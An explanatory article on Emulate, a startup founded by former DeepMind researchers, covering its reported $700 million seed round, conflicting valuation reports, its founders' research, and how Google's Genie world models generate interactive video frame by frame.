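# Emulate, the world-model startup founded by former DeepMind researchers, and its reported $700 million funding round

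## What was reported about Emulate, and how much of it is certain?

Emulate is a British artificial intelligence company founded in August 2026 by three former researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It works on world models, which are AI systems that predict how an environment will change, usually in response to actions taken in it. The company came to public notice on 17 September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that it was in advanced talks to raise up to $700 million in a seed round. Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, compared this report with a separate one from Bloomberg for the technology news site The Next Web. Both news organisations named the venture capital firms Index Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners as leaders of the round, which normally means that they negotiate the terms and invest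 the most. Both also reported that a third firm, Creandum, was taking part.

The Financial Times added that the parties had not agreed the terms, which might still change. Emulate, Index and Lightspeed gave Bloomberg no comment, and Creandum declined to comment. So the public evidence consists of two news reports about an unsigned deal. Other outlets repeated the news within hours, some inaccurately.

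### World models, seed rounds and valuations

A world model is software that predicts how a scene will change, such as whether a pushed mug will fall off a table. The type relevant here takes a picture of the current scene and an action, such as a push or a step to the left, and produces a picture of the scene a moment later. It can then use that picture and a new action to produce the next one. Repeating this a few thousand times lets someone at a keyboard walk through a generated world, an environment the model produces frame by frame without a hand-written game engine. In an ordinary video game, a programmer writes the rule that mugs fall, whereas a world model has only its training data to learn it from and may not learn it.

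Chatbots run on language models, which predict text. World models aim instead to simulate physics, dynamics and spatial relationships, according to the technology site The Decoder. *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026) traced the interest in them to current AI systems' trouble predicting what happens next. Dina lists their uses as training robots and AI agents (systems that choose actions to reach a goal) and making games and virtual worlds.

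Emulate's founders come from the team behind Google DeepMind's Genie series, the best-known world models. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes the third version, a model that turns a written prompt into a world a user can move through in real time. It ran at 24 frames per second and stayed consistent for a few minutes. Jack Parker-Holder is now one of Emulate's founders, along with Matthew McGill and Philip Ball.

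A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. Seed rounds are often small, but the term doesn't specify a size. When Applied Computing, a British company that builds AI for refineries and chemical plants, raised £9 million, Mundell's *AI startup driven by Imperial alumni closes £9m seed funding round* called it one of the largest seed rounds to date in British AI. The sum under discussion for Emulate is more than fifty times that. General Intuition, a New York firm in the same line of work as Emulate that trains AI agents on video game footage, announced a seed round of $133.7 million in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *General Intuition Aims to Raise Capital at $6 Billion Valuation*.

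The confusion over Emulate comes from the difference between pre-money and post-money valuations. The pre-money valuation is the value that the company and its investors agree on before the new cash goes in, and the post-money valuation is that value plus the cash. If a small firm agrees to a pre-money valuation of $8 million and raises $2 million, its post-money valuation is $10 million and the new investors own a fifth of it. If the pre-money valuation had been $10 million, the same $2 million would have bought only a sixth. A newspaper report of "a $10 million valuation" could mean either. For a company one month old, neither figure can be based on a record of sales. Both come from bargaining and depend heavily on how many investors want to get in.

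### Two prices, probably one deal

The Financial Times and Bloomberg agreed on the amount and the investors but seem to have differed by $700 million on the valuation. According to Dina, the Financial Times gave a pre-money valuation of $3.7 billion, while Bloomberg reported that Emulate was seeking a valuation of $3 billion before the new funds. Taken literally, the Financial Times figure would make Emulate worth $4.4 billion after a full $700 million round, and Bloomberg's would make it worth $3.7 billion.

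Other outlets covered the news on the same day and labelled the figures differently. Noriega (2026) reported it in Spanish for the news site Infobae, in *Exinvestigadores de Google DeepMind crean una startup*. In Chinese, Sina Finance (2026) published a one-sentence news flash, and two technology sites ran short items, TMTPost's *DeepMind前研究人员创办的AI初创公司据报拟融资7亿美元，估值或达30亿美元* and DoNews' *英国AI初创Emulate完成种子轮融资，估值达37亿美元* (2026).

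| Account | Figure | What the figure stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Dina, on the Financial Times | $3.7 billion | Value before the investment |
| Dina, on Bloomberg | $3 billion | Value before the investment |
| TMTPost, on unspecified reports | About $3 billion | Value before the investment |
| Noriega, on the Financial Times | About $3.7 billion | Value the deal could bring the company to |
| DoNews, no source given | $3.7 billion | Value after the investment |
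| Sina Finance, on the Financial Times | Close to $4 billion | Not specified |

The most likely explanation is a wrong label. The two reported valuations, $3 billion and $3.7 billion, differ by exactly the size of the round, which would be quite a coincidence if the two outlets really disagreed about the price. Noriega's reading of the Financial Times report, in which $3.7 billion is the valuation the company might reach through the deal, also fits. On this view, Bloomberg reported the valuation before the investment, the Financial Times reported the valuation after it, and the higher figure had been mislabeled "pre-money" by the time it appeared in The Next Web.

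That isn't proof. Noriega's phrasing could also describe a pre-money figure. Only DoNews explicitly calls the $3.7 billion post-money, and a note under its item says that an AI model generated the text, which gets more important points wrong. Sina Finance's "close to $4 billion" could mean $3.7 billion pre-money or post-money. Dina linked to the Financial Times article and reported that the two figures clashed, which gives his account some weight. Both newspapers could also be right about a pre-money price. Bloomberg's $3 billion was what Emulate was *seeking*, and the price can rise above what the seller first asked for when several investors want the same shares.

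Private valuations are often reported in loose wording, so a slip here would not be surprising. The Next Web's *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m*, about a robotics startup, reports that a round of that size "would value the company at roughly $3bn", but leaves unclear whether the $3 billion includes the $500 million. Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026), about the robotics company Physical Intelligence, avoids this ambiguity by giving a valuation of more than $11 billion "including dollars raised".

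Emulate's valuation is more likely to be $3 billion before the investment and $3.7 billion after it than $3.7 billion before and $4.4 billion after. New investors would hold about 19 per cent of the company in the first case and about 16 per cent in the second. The round was reported as "up to" $700 million, so Emulate may raise less. If it sold only $500 million of shares at a pre-money valuation of $3 billion, it would be valued at $3.5 billion after the round, and none of the published totals would be right.

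### What is confirmed, what is reported and what is unknown

Very little is confirmed, and most of what is confirmed concerns Google. Parker-Holder's part in Genie is certain, since Google published the Genie 3 announcement under his name. Emulate's existence, the month of its founding and the names of its three founders come from press reports. Dina and Noriega agree on all of these details and nobody has disputed them, so there is no particular reason to doubt them. Only DoNews' machine-written item mentions a London headquarters. Dina and Noriega say only that the company is British.

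The evidence for the talks is weaker. None of the accounts names a source for the amount, the price or the investors, and the four firms that would know all kept quiet. People who brief reporters about a live funding round are usually close to it, and some of them benefit if other investors hear a high number. But two newsrooms that had a lot to lose from a false story published the same amount and the same three investors. Their different prices are slight evidence that neither copied the other, because a newspaper copying its rival would probably have copied the price too.

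General Intuition, a company in the same field, provides a recent test of how far such reports can be trusted. On 18 June 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report, based on people familiar with the talks, that the company was discussing a raise of about $300 million at a valuation of just over $2 billion. A week later General Intuition announced $320 million at $2.3 billion, according to PYMNTS. The leak was right about the deal and slightly low on both numbers. But this is a single case, and it is easy to find because the deal went through. Failed talks are seldom announced, so checking leaks against announcements tends to make leaks look more reliable than they are.

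Emulate was reportedly in "advanced talks" with terms still open, so the two sides had not finished bargaining. At that stage either side can walk away, a new investor can join, or the amount can change, without anybody breaking a promise. In a typical venture round, the two sides first agree on price and control, then sign a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main conditions and is mostly not binding. Lawyers then draw up the contracts and the investors examine the company. The investors sign, pay and receive their shares only at the closing.

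The reports contain almost nothing about Emulate's business. Noriega describes a company in stealth mode with almost no public presence. TMTPost describes its work as AI systems that simulate and predict how the physical world behaves, which is a definition of a world model and could describe many companies. None of the accounts mentions a product, a customer, a first release date or the number of staff, or explains what Emulate would spend $700 million on. It is unclear whether the founders mean to sell simulators to robot makers, tools to game studios or something else.

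### Mistaken claims in circulation

Some coverage wrongly reported that Emulate completed the round in September. DoNews announced a completed seed round at a $3.7 billion valuation in its headline, but wrote in the article that the company had only announced it would soon finish. Even that overstates what is known, since Emulate gave no comment when Bloomberg asked. Noriega wrote in his headline that the startup had reached a $4 billion valuation within a month, but explained in the article that negotiations were still open and the $3.7 billion figure was not final.

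DoNews is also the source of the other error, that Genie is Emulate's core product. Genie belongs to Google, and Emulate's founders worked on it as Google employees. Google has continued developing it without them. On 27 October 2026, about two months after Emulate's founding, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a new version with sound and more advanced physics. DoNews also wrongly credits Emulate's supposed product with moving the share prices of game companies, including Roblox. *Exinvestigadores de Google DeepMind crean una startup* (Vazquez, 2026) places those market movements after a presentation of Genie in January, seven months before Emulate existed.

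Genie is a working system with published demonstrations, so anyone who mistakes it for Emulate's property will think that investors are buying a proven product. As far as anyone outside can tell, investors would be buying a share in a very young company whose founders know how to build such systems.

Another company called Emulate, based in Boston, has no reported connection with the British one. According to VCBacked's *Emulate*, it makes laboratory models for studying how diseases, medicines, chemicals and foods affect human health. The technology is called organ-on-a-chip because living human cells grow on a small device that imitates conditions inside an organ. The Boston company is years older and has its own investors. Searching funding databases for "Emulate" can easily return that company's funding history, and those figures don't apply to the AI company.

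### Where the round stands

As of 5 December 2026, eleven weeks after the first reports, there has been no news that the round has closed, that the parties have agreed on a price, or that the talks have failed. Vazquez's article, dated 25 September, reproduces Noriega's text of 17 September and adds no new reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

Emulate's silence is weak evidence about whether the round closed. Emulate has taken longer than General Intuition, which went from leak to announcement in a week, but a private company has no duty to announce a share sale, and Emulate was avoiding publicity before the newspapers found it. It could have closed the round in October without telling anyone, or it could just as easily still be negotiating, on terms quite different from those of September.

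## Who are the founders, and what did they work on?

Emulate has shown no product, so its founders' earlier work is the best clue to what it might build. Jack Parker-Holder led DeepMind's world-model team and has given interviews about his research for years. Philip Ball has published a number of papers, several with Parker-Holder. Matthew McGill has almost no public profile.

### Three careers

Before moving into AI, Parker-Holder earned a mathematics degree at Exeter and spent seven years at JPMorgan, which he joined in 2012. He was a trader in New York according to SXSW London's *Jack Parker-Holder*, and a vice president working as a quantitative researcher according to the University of Oxford. He seems to have done both jobs, since TWIML AI's *Jack Parker-Holder* lists both.

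He first encountered machine learning during a part-time master's degree at Columbia University, where he worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a score. In 2019 he began a doctorate at Oxford under Stephen Roberts on open-ended learning, the study of systems that keep finding new things to learn after mastering their first tasks. He also interned at Meta's London laboratory, where he worked on designing training environments automatically. At DeepMind he started the Genie project in 2022 and later led the World Models team.

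Roberts supervised Ball's doctorate too. On his personal page, from the fourth year of that doctorate, Ball lists master's degrees in engineering from Oxford and machine learning from Cambridge, and a spell as a management consultant at Accenture. He worked on reinforcement learning for video games at Microsoft Research, interned at Waymo, the driverless-car company, and was a visiting student in Sergey Levine's robot-learning group at Berkeley. His main interest was sample efficiency, or getting an agent to learn from less experience. The page predates his time at DeepMind. It is unclear exactly when he joined, but he was there by December 2024, when Google announced Genie 2.

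McGill is listed among the contributors to Genie 3 and Genie 4, and Dina names him as a founder of Emulate. Neither Google's announcements nor the press reports on Emulate describe his training, his earlier jobs or the part of the system he worked on. This lack of detail doesn't indicate how much he contributed, since many engineers at large laboratories build essential parts of a system and never give an interview.

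None of the three has publicly explained why he left DeepMind, and their departure dates are unclear. Parker-Holder was still speaking for Google at its I/O developer conference in May 2026, so he probably left between then and Emulate's founding in August. Ball was still presenting DeepMind's work in December 2025, when the NeurIPS workshop programme listed a talk on Genie 3 by him and his colleague Stephen Spencer. There is no comparable date for McGill.

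Dina noted that the funding talks came six weeks after Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chairman. No founder has mentioned the change as a reason for starting Emulate, and because people usually plan a company for some time before they found it, the planning may have begun before he stepped down.

### Levels that adapt to the agent

Much of Parker-Holder and Ball's published work addresses how to give an agent enough varied experience to become general. An agent that practises in a single maze tends to learn only that maze, and may walk into walls in another. A programmer can build a hundred mazes by hand, but at any given moment most of them will be too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from.

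Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, had software design the levels. Their method, called ACCEL, selects levels by a quantity known as regret:

regret = best possible score on the level − the agent's score on the level

Suppose the best possible score on a maze is 10. If the agent scores 9, its regret is 1 and there is little left to learn. If it scores 2, its regret is 8, so the maze is solvable and the agent is bad at it. If a maze has no route to the exit, the best possible score and the agent's score are both 0, so its regret is 0. Regret is therefore a better guide than difficulty alone, because software that only looked for levels where the agent fails would soon produce impossible ones.

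ACCEL starts with very simple levels and trains the agent on those with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. It then makes small random edits to these levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited versions that still have high regret. The best possible score is usually unknown, so ACCEL estimates regret from errors in the agent's own forecasts of its score. The levels grow more complicated as the agent improves. In tests on unfamiliar mazes, and on unfamiliar rough ground with a simulated two-legged walker, the resulting agents did better than those from earlier methods of automatic level design.

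A year later Parker-Holder co-wrote *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), for which a DeepMind team trained agents on a vast range of tasks in a 3D simulator. The agents could work out how to do a new task within minutes, about as fast as people.

Both projects were limited by what somebody had programmed into them. A maze editor can only make mazes, and even a very flexible simulator contains only its built-in objects and rules.

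### Experience from a diffusion model

Ball and Parker-Holder had meanwhile been working on learned simulators at Oxford. Ball's publication list includes two papers they wrote together years before Genie. *Ready Policy One* (2020) covers how an agent should explore to improve its world model with as few real trials as possible. For *Augmented World Models* (2021), they trained a world model on a fixed set of recordings, then deliberately distorted its physics as though the robot's body had changed. Policies, the learned rules by which an agent picks its next action, coped better with real changes in conditions when they had been trained in the distorted versions.

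These world models were small. Each covered a single task and typically predicted a few dozen numbers, such as the angles and speeds of a simulated robot's joints.

*Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball, Teh and Parker-Holder, 2023) took a different approach to scarce data. Many agents train repeatedly on stored records of their experience, each containing the situation, the action taken, the reward received and the situation that followed. An agent with few records can end up memorising their quirks. The researchers trained a diffusion model, a technique also used in image generators, to turn random noise into new records resembling the originals. They then generated a large number of these and trained the agent on both the original and new records.

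This greatly improved agents that learned from small recorded datasets, and the extra data made it possible to train larger neural networks. Agents that were still collecting experience could also train more on each real step, so they needed fewer real steps.

But a diffusion model trained on one robot's records produces more records of that robot doing roughly the same things. This makes experience easier to get without adding new kinds of environments.

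### Environments learned from video

Parker-Holder described how Genie began in an August 2025 interview, a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*. In 2022 the team was training general agents in simulators but lacked environments rich and diverse enough to make them as general as it wanted. The team had what he called "the crazy idea" of training a model to generate the environments.

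The obvious source was video, which exists in enormous quantities and shows far more of the world than any simulator. But a video of a game doesn't record which buttons the player pressed, and without actions an agent has nothing to control. Genie 1 got around this with latent actions, codes that the model infers from unlabelled video by comparing successive frames. The team trained one model on footage of platform games and another on robotics data. The inferred actions had consistent meanings, and people could use both models to create new worlds and move around in them. The paper won a best-paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

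The later versions brought the project back to agents. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) described a model that turns a single image into a 3D world. They generated a scene with a red door and a blue door, and SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, opened whichever door they told it to. It also completed other simple tasks. Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported that for Genie 3, the team gave a newer SIMA a set of goals in each of several generated worlds. These worlds stayed consistent for longer, so the agent could carry out longer sequences of actions.

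These demonstrations are good evidence that an agent can act in a generated world. Because SIMA had already been trained, they don't show that practising in such a world makes an agent more general, which was the reason for starting the project.

Some of Parker-Holder's early publications, on tuning algorithms and mathematical sampling methods, have little to do with environments, and McGill did not co-write any of the pre-Genie papers described here.

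### What the founders think world models are for

Nearly everything on record comes from Parker-Holder, and he said most of it as a Google employee, often while promoting a Google release.

He returns most often to the subject of training agents. In an early interview with Imbue, an AI company that runs a podcast, he argued that an agent could start with a simple problem and gradually face a wider range of them, and that this might eventually produce something more general. He compared this with his old job, saying that an investor can't expect to make money in every situation but can test a portfolio against any scenario a world model might generate and make sure that "we don't completely blow up". In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an explainer from 2026, he similarly argued that letting AI agents learn in the real world would be dangerous and costly, and that a simulation would give them a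 testing ground.

In the same piece, he also said a teacher could walk a bored class through ancient Rome, and people could find out what it is like to be a firefighter without endangering anyone. His co-lead Shlomi Fruchter talked more about entertainment and imagined a medium somewhere between film and games. When a16z speedrun asked Parker-Holder which application would grow first, he wouldn't choose, saying it was hard to predict for a new type of model.

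By May 2026, Parker-Holder was emphasizing robots more. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview with him and Google product manager Diego Rivas, robotics teams were still struggling with control, such as grasping any object or walking on any surface. Once they solved that, robots would have to understand how people behave in unpredictable situations. He saw the greatest potential for world models there, which was ambitious because Genie 3 could not yet simulate moving people well.

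He also compared the state of the field to that of language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Companies were building very different things under the name "world model", and he expected the market to consolidate around a few major companies.

Emulate's plans can only be inferred from these remarks. The company will most likely build a general world model, mainly to train agents and robots, given that Parker-Holder has worked towards that since his doctorate. His forecast of consolidation would also help explain the size of the round, since someone who expects only a few companies to survive has good reason to raise a lot of money early. Emulate might focus on games instead, though this seems less likely. Genie 1 was meant for agents but turned out to be fun to play, and a young company may go where its first customers are. Ball's and McGill's preferences are unknown, and each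 presumably has a say.

### Shared credit, and who stayed at Google

Parker-Holder started the Genie project, but the first paper was a large collaboration. In the Vector Institute's publication list, Jake Bruce is its first author and Parker-Holder its fourth. Google's credits for the later versions roughly show what each founder did.

| Version | Parker-Holder | Ball | McGill | Main group in the credits |
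|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2, December 2024 | Project lead | Key contributor | Not in the credits | 12 people |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | Co-lead with Fruchter | Contributor | Contributor | 23 people |
| Genie 4, October 2026 | Core contributor | Core contributor | Core contributor | More than 90 people |

On these lists, three of the 23 main contributors to Genie 3 are Emulate founders, including one of the model's two leaders. Dozens of other people are thanked for smaller contributions. Google lost more than the head count suggests, because one of the three led the project, but most of the people who know how to build such a system did not found Emulate. Some of them may have joined since, but the company has not published a staff list.

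Neither Spencer, the technical lead of Genie 2, nor Fruchter is a founder of Emulate. Fruchter's absence may matter more. He had co-led Google's video model Veo 2 and helped build GameNGen, a system that generated the game Doom as someone played it. Genie 2 didn't run in real time at full quality, which Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun was one reason for joining forces with Fruchter.

It is uncertain whether Fruchter and Spencer are still at Google. Hadsell and colleagues credit both as core contributors to Genie 4, but they also credit the three founders, who had started Emulate two months earlier. A credit shows that someone worked on the model, but that person may have left long before its release. The clearest evidence of continuity is that Raia Hadsell, Rivas, and Hang Qi signed the announcement. Hadsell had advised on the two previous versions, and Qi is listed first in the credits.

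Clune, who worked on Genie 1 and 2, is now a co-founder of a company called Recursive. Michael Dennis, who also worked on both, is a DeepMind research scientist, according to an undated MATS profile. Emulate's founders are part of a wider movement of researchers out of DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that the lab now hires about two people in research and advanced engineering for each one who leaves, down from about twelve in 2023.

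## How does a Genie-type world model work?

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of the technology behind Google's Genie models, and still the clearest description of how software can learn to simulate a world from video alone. The paper describes the first Genie, which produced small 2D platform games where a character runs and jumps between ledges. It needed about a second to generate each frame. Later versions have surpassed it, but Google has disclosed much less about them.

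Genie 1 has three parts. A video tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of whole numbers. A latent action model compares successive frames and infers the action that led from one to the next. A dynamics model predicts the next frame from the compressed frames and an action. Parker-Holder worked on the dynamics model, among other things.

### Compressing the picture

The training videos measured 160 by 90 pixels and ran at ten frames per second. Even a frame this small contains 14,400 pixels with three colour values each. A model that predicted all 43,200 values directly would use much of its capacity on details such as the exact shade of a cloud.

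The tokenizer cuts the frame into patches of about four by four pixels. An encoder network turns each patch into a list of 32 numbers, and the system swaps that list for the nearest match in a codebook, a learned collection of 1,024 such lists. Only the match's position in the codebook, called a token, goes to the dynamics model. A decoder network can rebuild the picture from the tokens. Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder together to make the rebuilt video look as much like the original as possible.

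The dynamics model trained on 942 billion tokens over 125,000 steps, each covering 512 clips of 16 frames, which works out to about 920 tokens per frame. Each token is one of 1,024 options and so takes 10 bits, which shrinks a frame from about 43,000 bytes to about 1,150.

Each token also carries information from earlier frames. When Bruce and colleagues tried a tokenizer that compressed every frame separately, the finished system generated less realistic video and responded less to its controls.

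### Inferring the missing buttons

To learn what actions do, a dynamics model needs examples of actions together with their consequences. Gameplay videos lack the button presses, and labelling them by hand would be slow and expensive, so the latent action model works the actions out from the pictures. It has an encoder E and a decoder D of its own:

ã_t = E(x_1, …, x_t, x_{t+1})

x̂_{t+1} = D(x_1, …, x_t, ã_1, …, ã_t)

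Here x_t is the frame at time t, ã_t is the latent action that links it to the next frame, and x̂_{t+1} is the decoder's prediction of that next frame. Only the encoder receives the real next frame. Training rewards accurate predictions, so the encoder has to use the latent action to pass on the information about that frame that most improves the decoder's prediction.

The encoder can pass along very little information. Genie 1 allows only eight latent actions, or three bits per frame, while the frame's tokens take about 9,200 bits. With a wider channel, the encoder could pass along a copy of the next frame, and a player would have no usable controls. Three bits can convey only the most important thing that can't be predicted from the earlier frames. In a platform game, this is usually the character's next action, since the scenery mostly continues as before.

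Suppose a training clip shows a knight standing at the edge of a pit, and in the next frame the knight's feet are a few pixels off the ground. The decoder can't determine from the earlier frames alone whether the knight will stand still, walk away or jump, so the prediction that minimizes its error is a blur of all three. The encoder also has the next frame, and it can send the decoder one of eight numbers, say 5. If it sends 5 whenever a character leaves the ground, and other numbers for other movements, the decoder's predictions improve. Over millions of clips from hundreds of games, 5 comes to mean "jump" for knights, robots and cartoon animals. The number is arbitrary, and another training run might use 2 for jumping.

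In Bruce and colleagues' published examples, latent actions corresponded to moving left, moving right, jumping and doing nothing. A new player has to try the numbers to learn which action each one produces. The researchers compared this to learning the buttons on a new controller.

A latent action describes a visible change, which isn't quite the same as a button press. If a player presses "jump" in mid-air and the game ignores it, the video shows an ordinary fall. An enemy walking into view also changes the picture, so some of the three bits meant for the player's action could end up encoding the enemy's movement. Bruce and colleagues found that allowing more than eight actions improved the model but made it harder for people and agents to play. Eight is plenty for a platform game, but a robot arm whose joints all move by different amounts would need many more.

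### Predicting the next frame

The dynamics model combines the tokens with the latent actions. Its prediction has this form:

ẑ_t ~ p_θ(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}, ã_1, …, ã_{t−1})

Here z_t is all the tokens of frame t, and ã_{t−1} is the latent action that leads from frame t−1 to frame t. The function p_θ gives the probability of each possible next frame, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. The bar means "given", and ~ means that the system draws the predicted tokens ẑ_t at random according to those probabilities. So the model uses every frame and action within its memory to calculate probabilities for the next frame's tokens, then samples from them.

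In training, the system hides at least half of the tokens at random, and the model has to fill them in. The penalty for each one is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

During play, the model generates each new frame in 25 rounds. In each round, it fixes some of the frame's 920 tokens and uses them to choose the rest. If it chose all 920 independently at once, the left half of the knight might be jumping while the right half stood still.

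Suppose a player draws a knight beside a pit and gives the sketch to Genie 1. The tokenizer turns the drawing into z_1, and the player enters 5. From z_1 and the action, the dynamics model predicts z_2, in which the knight is slightly higher, and the tokenizer's decoder turns z_2 into a picture. The player then enters the number for doing nothing. The model now has two frames in which the knight is moving upwards, so the most likely continuation is that the knight rises a little further, slows down and then falls. The model learned this arc from the many jumps in its training videos, and may get it wrong in scenes that look very different from them.

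During play, a person chooses the actions, so the system drops the latent action model's encoder and keeps only its list of eight actions. If the jump lasts half a second of game time, it takes up five frames, which Genie 1 needed about five seconds to generate.

### Training data, size and a test of the controls

Bruce and colleagues searched public videos for titles related to platform games and for words such as "speedrun" and "playthrough". They found 55 million clips of 16 seconds each, or about 244,000 hours, but many showed menus or streamers' faces. The team spent about ten hours rating 10,000 videos by hand, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used it to cut the collection to 6.8 million clips, or about 30,000 hours. A test model trained on the smaller set generated more realistic video than one trained on the full set.

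The final system had 10.7 billion parameters, 10.1 billion of them in the dynamics model, which the researchers trained on 256 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. They had first tried dynamics models with 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Each increase in size made the predictions more accurate, so they had good reason to expect a larger model to do better.

They also needed to check that the controls controlled anything, because a model can produce attractive video while ignoring its player. Their measure was:

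Δ_t PSNR = PSNR(x_t, x̂_t) − PSNR(x_t, x̂′_t)

PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how closely two images match, in decibels. Here x_t is the real frame, x̂_t is the frame the model generated using latent actions inferred from the real video, and x̂′_t is the frame it generated using random ones. If the actions have no effect, both generated frames are equally close to the real one on average, and the difference in PSNR is about zero. Bruce and colleagues measured this difference on the fourth frame. It was 1.91 for a version with 2.5 billion parameters on platform games, so random actions increased the squared error by roughly 55 per cent. It was 2.07 for a version trained on robot videos.

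These scores show that the actions matter, but not that each action always has the same meaning. If action 5 meant "jump" in one game and "left" in another, the score could still be high.

Better evidence on that point came from CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly absent from the training videos. The researchers used the latent action model to label recordings of an expert player, then trained an agent to imitate the labels. They translated the agent's latent actions into real buttons using a small set of recordings that included the button presses. With as few as 200 of these examples, the agent solved as many levels as one trained entirely on real button presses. The translation did not depend on what was on the screen, so it could only work if each latent action meant much the same thing throughout the game.

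### Diffusion in Genie 2, and what Google has disclosed since

Genie 2 still predicted one compressed frame at a time, but it produced each frame by diffusion, which turns noise into a frame step by step. Parker-Holder and colleagues described it as an autoregressive latent diffusion model. "Autoregressive" means that each frame depends on the ones before it, and "latent" means that the model works on compressed frames. Ball and Parker-Holder had earlier used diffusion to make training records for agents.

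Genie 1's dynamics model selects one of 1,024 entries in a fixed codebook for every patch. Genie 2's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds frames, produces grids of latent numbers for the diffusion process to clean up. Because these numbers can vary continuously, they can represent small shifts and fine shades that a fixed codebook rounds off, which is probably one reason the approach suited detailed 3D scenes.

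Genie 2 strengthened its controls with a technique called classifier-free guidance. The model makes one prediction with the player's action, c, and one without it, u, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = u + w × (c − u)

If the model predicts that a character will move two pixels without the action and six with it, a weight w of 1.5 moves the character eight pixels. A larger weight makes the controls more responsive but can also distort the picture. In its basic form, the technique doubles the computation because every step needs two predictions.

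Players controlled Genie 2 with a keyboard and mouse instead of eight unlabelled numbers. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not explain how the model learned to connect keys with its training videos. They might have used recordings that included key presses, or translated latent actions into key presses with a small labelled set, as in the CoinRun test.

Google has said even less about the architecture of Genie 3. Parker-Holder and Fruchter confirmed that it generates frames one after another, without relying on an explicit 3D model of the scene. In his interview with heise online, Parker-Holder called it "more of a language model than a classic video model", because classic video generators produce a whole clip at once. His comparison is about the order in which Genie 3 generates frames, so it doesn't show whether the model uses tokens, diffusion or some mixture.

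Hadsell and colleagues disclosed that Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, which Google also uses to generate video. In a robotics experiment, another Gemini model planned a task and sent the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation was running. 雷峰网, a Chinese technology site, points out in its analysis *拉爆游戏引擎？* that Google has not published the full network design or how the captions enter it. It is also unclear whether the network has formed an internal map of its scenes. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, argued that too little is public to rule one out, even though objects sometimes change when the camera moves.

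| Version | How it makes a frame | How users control it | What Google has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | Fills in tokens over 25 rounds | Eight latent actions | The trained model and its videos |
| Genie 2 | Removes noise from a compressed frame | Keyboard and mouse | Size, amount of video, source of the action labels |
| Genie 3 | One frame after another, by an undisclosed method | Navigation controls and text | Network design, size, training data |
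| Genie 4 | Builds on Gemini Omni, by an undisclosed method | Navigation controls, text and images | Full network design, how captions enter it |

Outsiders can therefore reproduce the basic idea more easily than the recent results. Bruce and colleagues included instructions for a miniature Genie that researchers can train on a single mid-range chip in under a week. What Google has kept private is mostly how to run a large model fast enough, and with enough memory, for someone to explore a detailed world.

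### Forty-two milliseconds per frame

At 24 frames per second, Genie 3 has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame. Genie 1 took about a second to produce a frame with one sixty-fourth as many pixels, in 25 rounds of around 40 milliseconds each. Genie 3 therefore has to complete an entire frame in about the time Genie 1 needed for a single round.

Diffusion makes it harder to generate frames in real time. A model that removes noise in 50 steps would have less than one millisecond for each step, while one that needs only four would have about ten. An ordinary video generator can spend several minutes on a short clip, but a world model can't prepare its frames far in advance because it doesn't yet have the player's next action.

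The player may also be far from the computer. As heise online described, each button press travels over the network to a cluster of TPUs, and the finished frame travels back. This trip adds to the delay the player notices, but it needn't use up any of the 42 milliseconds, since the cluster can start on the next frame while the last one is on its way. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the player sees the result of a button press after roughly 90 to 135 milliseconds, because the press may have to wait up to 42 milliseconds for the next frame to begin, and that frame takes another 42 to generate.

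A developer could loosen the time limit by generating frames in groups. The model would have 167 milliseconds to generate a group of four, but the player's actions would then take effect only six times a second. That could work for slow games, but it would be a problem for games that depend on quick reactions.

### One minute of memory

Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave Genie 3 a memory of about one minute. If the user leaves a building and returns within that time, it should look the same. A session could last longer, but the model could not refer back to frames more than about a minute old. One minute at 24 frames per second is 1,440 frames, while Genie 1 could refer back only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of game time.

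A world model with a short memory can lose a player's location. In a note on the Genie 2 announcement by Parker-Holder and colleagues, the programmer Simon Willison recalled Oasis, a Minecraft imitation that the companies Decart and Etched had released a month earlier. Whenever players looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis lost their location and generated a new world. This probably happened because all the frames in its memory soon showed only sky, which looks much the same from anywhere.

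Longer memory takes more computation because transformers, the type of network used in all the parts of Genie 1, compare tokens with one another to find out which are relevant. Sixteen frames of 920 tokens make 14,720 tokens, and comparing each with every other would take about 217 million comparisons per layer. Genie 1 reduced this to about 14 million by comparing tokens within the same frame, and then comparing each token only with those at the same position in other frames. Doubling the number of frames then roughly doubles the number of comparisons instead of quadrupling it.

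Even at Genie 1's tiny picture size, a minute of video, or 1,440 frames, contains about 1.3 million tokens. A transformer normally stores intermediate results for each past token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new frame. In a dynamics model the size of Genie 1's, with 48 layers and 36 attention heads in each, these results would take up roughly 0.9 megabytes per token. Storing them would take about 13 gigabytes for 16 frames and 1.2 terabytes for a minute, so a single player would fill the memory of a dozen or more high-end AI chips.

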